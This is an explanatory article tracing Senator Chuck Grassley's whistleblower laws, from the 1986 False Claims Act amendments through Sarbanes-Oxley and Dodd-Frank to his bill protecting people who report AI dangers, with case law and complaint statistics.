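# Chuck Grassley's whistleblower laws and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

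## The False Claims Act amendments of 1986 and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989

Chuck Grassley is a Republican senator from Iowa and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He entered the Iowa legislature in 1959, moved to the U.S. House in 1975 and has sat in the Senate since 1981. He has worked on whistleblower law for most of that time. A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid employers from punishing people who report AI dangers, security gaps or violations of federal law. Many of the bill's provisions come from laws much older than the AI industry. Grassley led the passage of some of those laws and co-sponsored others.

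Grassley said in remarks about the AI bill that a whistleblower "can be anybody" (Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 2025). He said he mostly hears from government workers, many of whom would not call themselves whistleblowers.

Whistleblower laws encourage people to report wrongdoing in two ways. Some give a person who exposes a fraud on the government a share of the money the government recovers. Others protect whistleblowers from retaliation, meaning firing, demotion, threats or other harm by an employer because of a report. A report that an employer may not lawfully punish is a protected disclosure. The 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act combined payment with protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 offered federal employees protection without payment, and the AI bill also offers only protection.

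### What Grassley changed in 1986

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. The law allowed qui tam suits, which private people bring on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered. Under the original law, a defendant found liable owed double the government's losses plus $2,000 for each false claim, and the person who sued kept half.

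That half share attracted opportunists. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the defendants complained that the plaintiff had simply copied the government's criminal indictment, but the Supreme Court let the suit stand. Congress responded the same year by barring any suit based on information the government already had. It also cut the private share to at most 10% if the government took over the case and 25% if it did not.

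The bar could also stop honest whistleblowers from suing if they had told the government about the fraud first. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out a Medicaid fraud suit by Wisconsin because the state, which had uncovered the fraud itself, had already reported it to federal officials.

Grassley came to the problem through military spending. He worked with Pentagon insiders such as Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst who had lost his job after telling Congress about overruns on the C-5 transport plane. In 1985 the Defense Department's inspector general testified that 45 of the 100 largest defense contractors were under investigation. Grassley introduced his bill that August, and Representative Howard Berman, a California Democrat, led the effort in the House. President Reagan signed the amendments in October 1986.

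The amendments raised the damages from double to triple the government's loss. They also raised the penalty for each false claim to between $5,000 and $10,000, a range that has since gone up with inflation. A defendant that confesses within 30 days of learning about the violation and cooperates fully can have the damages reduced to double the loss.

The 1986 amendments also made cases easier to prove. Some courts had required proof that the defendant specifically intended to defraud the government, which is hard to show in a large company where one office does the work and another sends the bill. Since 1986, it has been enough to show that the defendant knew a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The law still does not cover honest mistakes or ordinary carelessness. Congress also settled that the government or the whistleblower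 need only prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claims are more likely true than not.

Then there was the money. Congress replaced the old ceilings with guaranteed ranges: 15 to 25% of the proceeds if the government joins the suit, and 25 to 30% if it stays out and the whistleblower carries the case alone. Suppose a contractor sends the government $10 million in false bills, the government loses the whole amount, and the court awards full damages. Leaving aside the penalties on each bill, the sums come out like this:

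| | Rules of 1943 | Rules of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $20 million | $30 million |
| Whistleblower's share if the government joins | At most $2 million | $4.5 to $7.5 million |
| Whistleblower's share if it does not | At most $5 million | $7.5 to $9 million |

The minimum share matters as much as the larger totals. Under the 1943 rules a judge could award a token sum, but a whistleblower with a sound case can now count on at least 15% of the recovery, with some exceptions. The share drops to 10% or less when the suit rests mainly on certain information that is already public. A court can also reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a whistleblower convicted of taking part in it gets nothing.

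The last of the 1986 changes, and the most important for the later laws, was a ban on retaliation, section 3730(h) of title 31 of the U.S. Code. Workers can sue in federal court if their employer fires, demotes, suspends, threatens or harasses them for helping with a False Claims Act case. Those who win are entitled to reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. In 2009, Congress extended the protection to contractors and agents, and to people who try to stop a fraud without filing suit.

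The clause protects only efforts to stop false claims on the government, so an engineer who warns that a product is dangerous has no case under it unless the warning also concerns such a fraud. Several appeals courts also require the worker to prove that the firing would not have happened without the whistleblowing. The 1989 Act protected a wider range of warnings and required less proof that the whistleblowing led to the firing.

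### How the suits work and what they have recovered

A whistleblower files a qui tam suit in secret, and only the government receives the complaint. It stays under seal for 60 days, and a court can extend that period for good cause, as Judge Don Willett (2026) explained in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a Fifth Circuit decision of November 13. Officials use the time to investigate and decide whether to join. If they join, they take charge of the case. Otherwise, the whistleblower may go on alone, but the government can still step in later and ask the court to end the suit.

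A whistleblower has a financial stake in a qui tam suit but doesn't fully control it, because the government can seek to have it dismissed even after declining to join. The government did this in Brook Jackson's suit, which questioned whether the trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine had been sound. Government lawyers called the case weak, expensive to fight and at odds with public health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal and rejected her separate retaliation claim against her employer, Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer.

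According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, settlements and judgments in the year ending in September 2025 were the highest in the law's history, and recoveries since 1986 now exceed $85 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits that year; the previous record was 980. Those suits and earlier ones accounted for more than $5.3 billion, over three-quarters of the year's total. The announcement credits Grassley's leadership for the 1986 changes.

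Not all of that money has been collected. *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), from the Anti-Fraud Coalition, a group that supports qui tam suits, notes that the total includes large judgments still on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Without Janssen, the total would have been about $5.2 billion. Health care cases made up over $5.7 billion of the total, because Medicare and Medicaid pay enormous numbers of bills and a false bill leaves a measurable loss. The figures are good evidence that paying insiders exposes fraud, but they provide little evidence of how well section 3730(h) protects the insiders' jobs, and none about dangers that cost the Treasury no money.

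### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam suits now face a serious constitutional challenge. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and several other companies in 2019, alleging that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get higher Medicare payments. The government declined to join. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case and became the first judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

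Mizelle started from the Appointments Clause, which requires that the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "officers of the United States". Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer is someone who exercises significant federal authority and holds a continuing position established by law. Mizelle found that a person suing for the government meets both conditions. In a passage quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring, she wrote that Zafirov had "appointed herself", which she was not allowed to do.

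Zafirov replied that she was not an officer. Breen, Lee and Fundakowski write in *How 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Review Could Affect FCA Litigation* that her appeal brief presented people like her as private parties pursuing claims that the government has partly assigned to them. The Supreme Court had used the same idea in 2000 when it held that such plaintiffs have standing to sue, but it left open the question about executive power. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports in *11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* that the Justice Department sided with Zafirov and urged the appeals court to uphold the Act.

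On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit unanimously vacated Mizelle's ruling. According to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), the central reason was that a qui tam plaintiff does not hold a "continuing" position, since the role belongs to one person in one case and ends with that case. Four other circuits had already rejected the same challenge.

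Zafirov has not finally won, however. The panel sent the case back to the district court to consider two further arguments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). One is based on the clause that vests executive power in the president, and the other on the president's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Both depend on whether a private person can enforce federal law without more presidential control. The Jackson decision helps the defenders of qui tam on that question because it confirms that the government can decline to join a suit, then intervene later and have it dismissed.

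More rulings are likely, because similar challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits in September 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Third Circuit case is Janssen's appeal, so the $1.6 billion judgment is at stake. Three Supreme Court justices, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, have voiced doubts about qui tam suits. Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) identifies those doubts as support for Mizelle's original position. The dispute is about private people suing in the government's place. A law that only protects against retaliation does not raise this problem, because a worker who sues over their own firing enforces their own rights.

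### The 1989 Act and its burden of proof

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 gave federal employees their first general whistleblower protection. It worked badly because an employee had to prove that a disclosure was a "significant" or "motivating" reason for the punishment, and managers rarely write such reasons down.

Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, led the effort to fix it. Grassley co-sponsored Levin's bill and was one of its main Republican supporters. Reagan refused to sign a first version in 1988. Congress passed a revised version the next year, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Whistleblower Protection Act in April 1989.

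The Act's most influential idea is a two-step rule of proof. First, the employee must show that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's action, meaning that it played some part, however small, even if the agency also had other reasons. Congress later clarified that an employee can pass this contributing factor test without direct evidence of motive by showing that the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterward.

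The burden then moves to the agency, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing if the employee had said nothing. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the criminal standard of beyond a reasonable doubt.

A hypothetical safety inspector reports faked test results. Two months later her manager, who knows about the report, fires her for lateness. Under the old rule she would probably lose if the lateness was real, because she could not prove the manager's main reason for firing her. Under the 1989 rule the timing satisfies the first step, and the agency then has to justify the firing. Judges look at how strong the evidence of lateness is, whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated other late employees who had reported nothing. If those employees were equally late and kept their jobs,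 the agency will struggle to justify firing her.

Much of the rule's appeal is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the personnel files and knows why it acted. Congress has since copied the rule into many laws for private workers, including some under which complaints go to the Labor Department. However, an agency with a decent but undocumented reason to dismiss someone may lose a case it deserves to win.

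### Danger without a broken law

The 1989 Act kept the 1978 list of subjects that a protected disclosure can cover. Most are forms of misconduct: violations of law, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority and gross mismanagement (narrowed from "mismanagement" in 1989). The remaining item, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", covers warnings about serious hazards even where nobody has broken a law. The employee must reasonably believe that the evidence shows such a danger, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

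The phrase "substantial and specific" was a deliberate limit, which a Senate committee illustrated in 1978 with two examples. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment would not be protected, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be. The difference is that the engineer can point to a particular system and a particular way it could fail.

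Courts have since had to decide less clear cases. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that her force was too small to keep parks and monuments safe. In 2010 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that then heard nearly all of these cases, set out the factors to weigh: how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Chambers eventually won her job back. Under this test, a warning about a grave harm is still less likely to qualify if the harm is distant or uncertain.

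### How courts narrowed the Act and Congress repaired it

The Federal Circuit read the rest of the 1989 Act much more narrowly than Congress had intended. In 1995 it ruled that complaining to the wrongdoers was not a protected disclosure. In 1998 it excluded reports that employees made as part of their normal duties, so inspectors and auditors lost protection for reporting the problems they were employed to find. In 2000 it excluded disclosures of information that was already known.

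The most damaging ruling for whistleblowers was *LaChance v. White* in 1999. The court said that judges should presume officials act properly unless there is "irrefragable" proof otherwise, meaning proof that is impossible to refute. Taken literally, this standard required an employee to offer stronger proof than a prosecutor needs for a murder conviction, just to show that their belief in the wrongdoing was reasonable.

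Congress undid these rulings in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. Senator Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, sponsored it, and Grassley was again a co-sponsor. A disclosure no longer loses protection because the employee made it to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing, because someone else had already revealed the information, or because of the employee's motive. Reports made in the course of normal duties are also protected, although the 2012 Act required extra proof of retaliation for them, a requirement Congress later limited to people whose main job is investigating wrongdoing. Substantial evidence is now enough to overcome the presumption in favor of officials. The 2012 Act also restricted gag agreements in government and let employees take appeals to other circuits, at first as an experiment, so that one court could no longer settle the law alone.

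Congress took 13 years to respond to *LaChance*. That delay gives drafters reason to specify which reports they mean to protect, since courts can narrow a broad phrase case by case until it has little effect.

### Federal contractors and S. 4631

The 1989 Act covers federal employees, but private companies do much of the government's work. Congress added the danger standard to the law for defense contractors in 2008 and included it in a new law for civilian contractors, passed as part of the annual defense bill for 2013. The civilian law began as a four-year trial, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. Contractor employees complain first to an agency's inspector general and can later go to court. The contributing factor test also applies to their claims.

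Grassley is working with Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, to close the remaining gaps. Peters brought one version of their proposal, S. 874, to the Senate floor in April 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). On May 21 he introduced a replacement, S. 4631, for himself and Grassley (U.S. Congress, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate passed it the same day without objection.

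The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would leave the danger standard unchanged but extend protection to contractors and grant recipients themselves, former employees who made their disclosures before they left, and individuals who work under personal services contracts. It would also protect refusing an order to break a law related to a federal contract or grant. No private agreement could waive these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes.

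The bill also addresses retaliation requested by federal officials. Under present law, a contractor can escape liability for punishing a worker if a federal official with the authority to order the punishment did so. S. 4631 would close that exception by declaring that no official has such authority, and agencies could propose discipline for an official who makes the request.

The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on July 20. During the debate, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri thanked Peters and Grassley for their leadership and cited a finding by the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development that weak protections had discouraged contractors from coming forward (Congressional Record, 2026). The House and Senate bills are nearly identical except on intelligence work. The Senate bill would repeal the present exemption for intelligence agencies and their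 contractors, while the House bill excludes intelligence contractors (FEDmanager, *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*).

That difference has kept the measure from becoming law. The House took up S. 4631 itself on November 30, and its schedule, reproduced in Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026), listed the bill "as amended". An amended bill would have to go back to the Senate. Members of both parties spoke for the bill and it carried on a voice vote, but its manager, Representative Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin, then objected that too few members were present. The House postponed the recorded vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

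## The Sarbanes-Oxley protections and how a retaliation complaint is decided

The False Claims Act, the Whistleblower Protection Act and the contractor laws deal with the government's money and work. In 2001, an accountant who found that a company was deceiving its shareholders had no federal protection for reporting it, and in some states no protection at all. That changed after the collapse of Enron, a Houston energy trading company that had used thousands of off-the-books entities to overstate its profits and hide its debts.

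In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a senior Enron employee, tried to report accounting irregularities at the highest levels of the company. Enron then asked its outside lawyers about the risks of firing people who made such reports. They replied by e-mail that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers and that the state's supreme court had twice refused to let them sue. The e-mail appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), along with press accounts of similar cases. A UBS Paine Webber adviser in Houston said he lost his job for telling clients to sell Enron stock. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, apparently took a partner off the account after he expressed doubts about its practices. Watkins did not go to the authorities until she received a subpoena, and by then Andersen had shredded "tons" of documents.

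### Who wrote section 806

Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in March 2002 with three Democratic cosponsors. Grassley reshaped its whistleblower section the next month with an amendment that Leahy cosponsored and the committee adopted unanimously.

The amendment mostly narrowed the bill. The earlier text let workers sue in federal court immediately. Grassley's version required them to go to the Labor Department first and let them sue only if the department had not decided within six months. It also cut the filing deadline from 180 days to 90 and removed the enhanced penalties and a provision on arbitration agreements. In a joint statement with seven other Republicans, Grassley said the original damages could have encouraged frivolous claims. The group wanted corporate whistleblowers to have much the same protection Congress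 had given airline workers in 2000, and accepted the route to court as a compromise.

The bill became part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed in July 2002. The whistleblower provision is section 806 of that Act, codified as section 1514A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Leahy (2002) described himself in *Legislative History of Title VIII of HR 2673* as the author of the whole title that contains it. Six months later, Leahy (2003) told the Senate in *Corporate Whistleblower Protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that he and Grassley had "crafted it together". The committee's records support both statements, since they show that the bill was Leahy's and that much of the enforcement procedure came from Grassley.

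Grassley also defended the section against his own party's administration. Within hours of the signing, the White House announced that the section would protect reports to Congress only if they were part of an authorized investigation. Under that interpretation, an employee who called her senator could have lost protection. Grassley and Leahy objected in a series of letters, and in January 2003 the Labor Department agreed that the law covers complaints to any individual member of Congress.

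### Whom the section protects, and for what

The current text, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to companies whose securities are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or that must file reports with it. It also covers their subsidiaries, credit rating agencies, and the contractors and agents of all these firms. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the section protects a contractor's own employees too. Otherwise, the section largely does not cover privately held companies.

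To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the conduct violates the federal laws on mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, an SEC rule, or any federal law on shareholder fraud. The employee can report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists. Sarbanes-Oxley also has no equivalent of the 1989 Act's protection for warnings of a substantial and specific danger.

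### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose Dana, an accountant at a publicly traded software company, tells the finance director in March that the company is recording sales before customers have signed. On May 1 the company fires her and says it is reorganizing the department.

Dana has 180 days, until October 28, to complain to the Labor Department. She files on June 1. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, also investigates retaliation complaints under this and many other laws.

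The procedure and the rules of proof come from the 2000 law for airline workers, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), often called AIR21. That law took its two-stage test from the 1989 Act. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Grassley and Wyden, 2023), a Supreme Court filing, says that Grassley led the effort to put the test into the aviation law. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had earlier sponsored the House legislation that brought the test to nuclear workers, the first private employees to have it.

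OSHA investigates only if Dana's complaint indicates that she made a protected report, that the company knew about it, that the company then harmed her, and that the report may have contributed to the harm. As under the 1989 Act, close timing can be enough to suggest the connection. The company can still end the investigation at this point by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

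The final decision follows the same two stages, except that Dana must now prove that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. If a reorganization plan from January already listed her job, the company will probably win, even if the finance director was glad to see her go. The company will have a much harder time defending the dismissal if it added her job to the list a week after her report and no other accountant lost theirs.

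If OSHA finds for Dana, it can order the company to take her back while the case continues. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the evidence afresh. The loser can ask the Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision, and then go to a federal appeals court. The department uses much the same sequence for other laws, including the one protecting people who report money laundering, which is covered by its *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025).

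From November 28, Dana can start again in federal court and ask for a jury if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint and she has not delayed the decision in bad faith. The three levels of review rarely finish that quickly, so a persistent complainant can usually get to court. But if OSHA dismisses her complaint in September and she does not object within 30 days, the dismissal becomes final and she loses the right to sue. Airline workers do not have this option, although their law supplied the rest of the procedure. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, like Sarbanes-Oxley, would send complaints to the Labor Department first and then allow a suit.

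If Dana wins, she is entitled to her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Unlike the False Claims Act, Sarbanes-Oxley does not double the back pay.

### Why so few complaints succeed

Supporters expected the two-stage test to help workers win. The law professor Richard Moberly checked whether it had in his 2007 paper, *Unfulfilled Expectations*. He coded more than 700 OSHA case files obtained through Freedom of Information requests. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, describes the sample as 470 complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005 and all 236 administrative appeals filed by June 2006. OSHA decided 361 of the complaints and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6%. Workers won 6.5% of appeals to the Labor Department's judges. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, had called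 the law "a revolution" in 2002. Its president later called it "a disaster", according to a press report reproduced by The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents workers.

The results did not improve. By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). The latest year on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page is fiscal 2023, and figures from OSHA for that year and the five before it give these outcomes:

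| Outcome of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints at OSHA | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 2 | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 17 | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 73 | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 83 (10%) |
| Worker moved the case to federal court | 12 | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 114 | 803 |

Workers get something more often than the 1% in the top row suggests. About a fifth of the complaints ended in a settlement, though the figures don't show how large the settlements were. Another tenth went to court, and OSHA's table doesn't include the outcomes of those cases. Counting only the cases OSHA either upheld or dismissed allows a rough comparison with Moberly's 3.6%. Workers won nine of those 475 cases, or 1.9%.

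Moberly blamed much of the problem on how officials read the law. In testimony to a House subcommittee, quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), he said they concentrated on whether someone was the "right" type of whistleblower. That meant a worker who had reported the right kind of misconduct to the right person, worked for the right kind of company and filed within the deadline, which was then 90 days. The department's judges found that more than 95% of cases failed at least one of these tests as a matter of law. If so, the generous rules of proof hardly mattered, because most workers lost before anyone considered why the company had fired them.

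Grassley (2017) made a similar complaint in *Brief of Senator Charles Grassley as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, recalling evidence that the department had dismissed too many cases because it read the law's scope too narrowly. He and Leahy had pressed the department about this in 2010.

There is also evidence of poor investigations. The Labor Department's inspector general examined a year of OSHA's work under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws and found that about 80% of the investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. Investigators told GAO, Congress's auditing agency, that they needed more training and legal help with complex statutes. The number of OSHA whistleblower investigators then fell from 100 in fiscal 2014 to 76 in fiscal 2018, while complaints under all its laws rose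 29%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Complaints Up; Investigator Count Down*. JD Supra reports that a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle workplace safety claims, and would reassign the other investigators.

Corporate defense lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that the complaints themselves were to blame, which is plausible up to a point. Filing is free, many people who lose their jobs feel wronged, and employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims before OSHA rules on them. Even excellent investigators would dismiss many cases. But when four in five investigations are incomplete, a dismissal is weak evidence that the worker had no case. Weak claims and poor investigations probably both contribute to the dismissals, but the statistics can't show how much each contributes.

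### What the Dodd-Frank Act added

Congress responded to some of these complaints in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The Act restored the 180-day deadline, which Grassley's amendment had cut to 90 days, and guaranteed a jury trial in federal court. It expressly extended section 1514A to subsidiaries and rating agencies. It also barred companies from using employment contracts to waive workers' rights under the section or to force their claims into private arbitration.

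Grassley did not vote for Dodd-Frank as a whole, but in his 2017 brief he says that he supports its whistleblower protections and "consulted with the drafters" about them. This is evidence that he gave advice, but it does not make him an author of the Act.

Dodd-Frank also created a separate program at the SEC. People whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. The program has its own retaliation clause, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h), with stronger remedies than the Sarbanes-Oxley section:

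| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Complaint to OSHA | Suit in federal court |
| Time limit | 180 days | Six years from the retaliation, or three from learning the key facts, up to a maximum of ten |
| Back pay | Single, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Is a report to a supervisor enough? | Yes | No, since 2018 |

### Reports inside the company

The last row comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers claimed that Digital Realty, a company that owns data centers, fired him for complaining internally about suspected misconduct. DRI (2018), an association of defense lawyers that supported the company, notes that he had not complained to the SEC.

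The Dodd-Frank clause defines a "whistleblower" as someone who gives information to the SEC, but its list of protected acts includes disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley requires or protects, and employees make many of those to their bosses. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Somers.

Grassley filed his brief in support of Somers in October 2017. He pointed out that auditors must generally report illegal acts to management and the board before going outside the company, so a rule that protected only people who reported to the SEC would leave auditors unprotected when they followed that procedure. He also argued that the rule would lead employees to skip internal channels and go straight to the government. Business groups had lobbied for years for whistleblowers to report internally first.

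In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Somers, applying Congress's definition of "whistleblower" regardless of any practical drawbacks. Grassley's argument about incentives still seems right to me as policy, but the justices followed the statute's wording. Someone who has told only a supervisor must therefore rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, with its 180-day deadline, while someone who has also gone to the SEC can sue under Dodd-Frank if the company punishes them for the internal report.

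### Retaliatory intent

Trevor Murray's case tested the two-stage proof. UBS hired him in 2011 to write research on mortgage-backed securities, and SEC rules required him to certify that the research reflected his independent views. He told his superiors that the sales team was pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, a month after he complained to senior leaders. The Labor Department took no action on his retaliation complaint, so he sued, and a jury awarded him $903,300. The Second Circuit overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

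Grassley and Wyden filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* with the Government Accountability Project urging the Supreme Court to take the case, and filed again in June 2023 after it did. They pointed out that the Second Circuit had never mentioned section 1514A's "Burdens of proof" paragraph, which adopts the aviation law's test. That test requires no proof of a hostile motive. They also argued that it would make little sense for Congress to give employers the heavier burden and then require workers to prove what was in a manager's mind.

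The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a group that supports business interests, sided with UBS. It said UBS had let Murray go because it was cutting back the business he covered, and warned that a ruling for him would make it harder to fire underperforming workers. The SEC backed Murray, but two commissioners dissented in a statement (SEC, 2023).

The Court ruled 9 to 0 for Murray in February 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, the Court held that a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision but need not prove retaliatory intent. The employer still wins if it can show that it would have cut the job anyway.

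In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again and ordered a new trial, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The appeals court held that Murray's report must actually have contributed to the firing. The disputed wording closely follows the definition Grassley gave on the Senate floor in 1989, which covered any factor that "tends to affect in any way the outcome". Congress never wrote that definition into section 1514A or the aviation law.

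## The Whistleblower Protection Caucus and Grassley's letters to AI companies

A retaliation case like Trevor Murray's can last more than a decade. A senator who hears from a whistleblower can act much faster by writing to the employer and publishing the letter. Grassley has done this with federal agencies for decades and, since 2024, with AI companies, which have less reason to answer him.

### The caucus

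Grassley announced the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus on February 25, 2015 (Orr, 2015, *Bipartisan Group of Senators Launches Whistleblower Protection Caucus*). He became its chairman, and Ron Wyden its vice-chairman. The other founders were Republicans Ron Johnson, Mark Kirk, Deb Fischer and Thom Tillis and Democrats Barbara Boxer, Claire McCaskill, Tammy Baldwin and Ed Markey.

Grassley and Wyden were still co-chairs of the caucus in March 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). The most recent full roster that seems to be public lists 18 senators: nine Republicans, eight Democrats and one independent, Kyrsten Sinema (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 2023). Sinema and one of the Democrats, Tom Carper, have since left the Senate. Fifteen senators sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Designating July 30, 2026, as "National Whistleblower Appreciation Day"* (2026), but several of them were not on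 the 2023 roster, so the sponsors are only a rough guide to current membership.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee announced at the launch that the caucus would discuss legislation, collect information about whistleblower issues, and train Senate offices to handle disclosures and complaints of retaliation. The training matters because the first person a whistleblower reaches may be a junior aide who has never had to protect a source. The caucus is an informal group and can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the Senate floor, which are powers that belong to committees.

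Its members can still act together, as when eleven of them wrote to 17 federal agencies in March 2017 asking for a culture that welcomes disclosures, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden (2017). Besides their brief for Murray, Grassley and Wyden have filed a Supreme Court brief in *Farrington*, a case about federal employees, according to a thank-you letter from the Make It Safe Coalition, a whistleblower advocacy group.

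Grassley's work on individual cases has had the most concrete results. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley (2026) credits him with helping to restore the careers of at least 16 whistleblowers in one year, at agencies including the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service. The count is his own office's, but agencies plausibly listen to him because Congress sets their budgets and the Senate confirms most of their leaders, powers they don't have over private companies.

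### Gag agreements in government

In his first letter to OpenAI, Grassley presented the company's contracts as a new example of the restrictive nondisclosure agreements he said he had warned about for over a decade. He cited a statement from 2014 and two letters from 2017, all concerning the federal government.

A nondisclosure agreement forbids a worker from revealing the employer's information. Government agencies need these agreements to protect classified material, but broad wording can make employees think they may not report misconduct to anyone. In 1988 Grassley introduced an amendment to a spending bill to prevent this, and Congress has repeated the language in nearly every spending law since. Grassley (2013) said he wrote the permanent version in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which he worked on with Senator Akaka.

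This "anti-gag" provision allows nondisclosure agreements but requires each one to include a notice that the employee may still report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles federal whistleblower complaints. An agency can't enforce an agreement that lacks the notice.

An employee who signs a form without the notice cannot tell from the form that it is unenforceable, so she may stay silent for years because of a promise that no court would hold her to. The provision therefore works only if agencies rewrite their forms, and Grassley has had great trouble getting them to do so.

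In May 2013, Grassley asked all 15 executive departments what they had done. Ten months later, 11 had replied, ten of them incompletely. Grassley then graded all 15, according to JD Supra. The Treasury got the highest grade, a B+, eight departments got a C, two got a D, and the four that had not replied failed. The Justice Department was one of the four, even though Grassley had written to it a second time to warn that an FBI form might break the law. He told the department's inspector general that he "never received a response" to the first letter, according to Grassley's office.

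The 2014 statement cited in the OpenAI letter was about these failures. In September 2017 Grassley again raised agencies' agreements with the Office of Special Counsel, and that October he wrote to Attorney General Jeff Sessions about a nondisclosure agreement in a uranium case. In March 2024, 12 years after the provision became permanent, Grassley (2024) told the inspector general's office at AmeriCorps, the national service agency, that agencies were still leaving out the notice. Two years later he introduced S. 4099, which would extend the requirement to government corporations such as the Tennessee Valley Authority.

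### OpenAI's exit agreements

The anti-gag provision does not apply to private companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to decide whether to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have forbidden him to criticize the company for life. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

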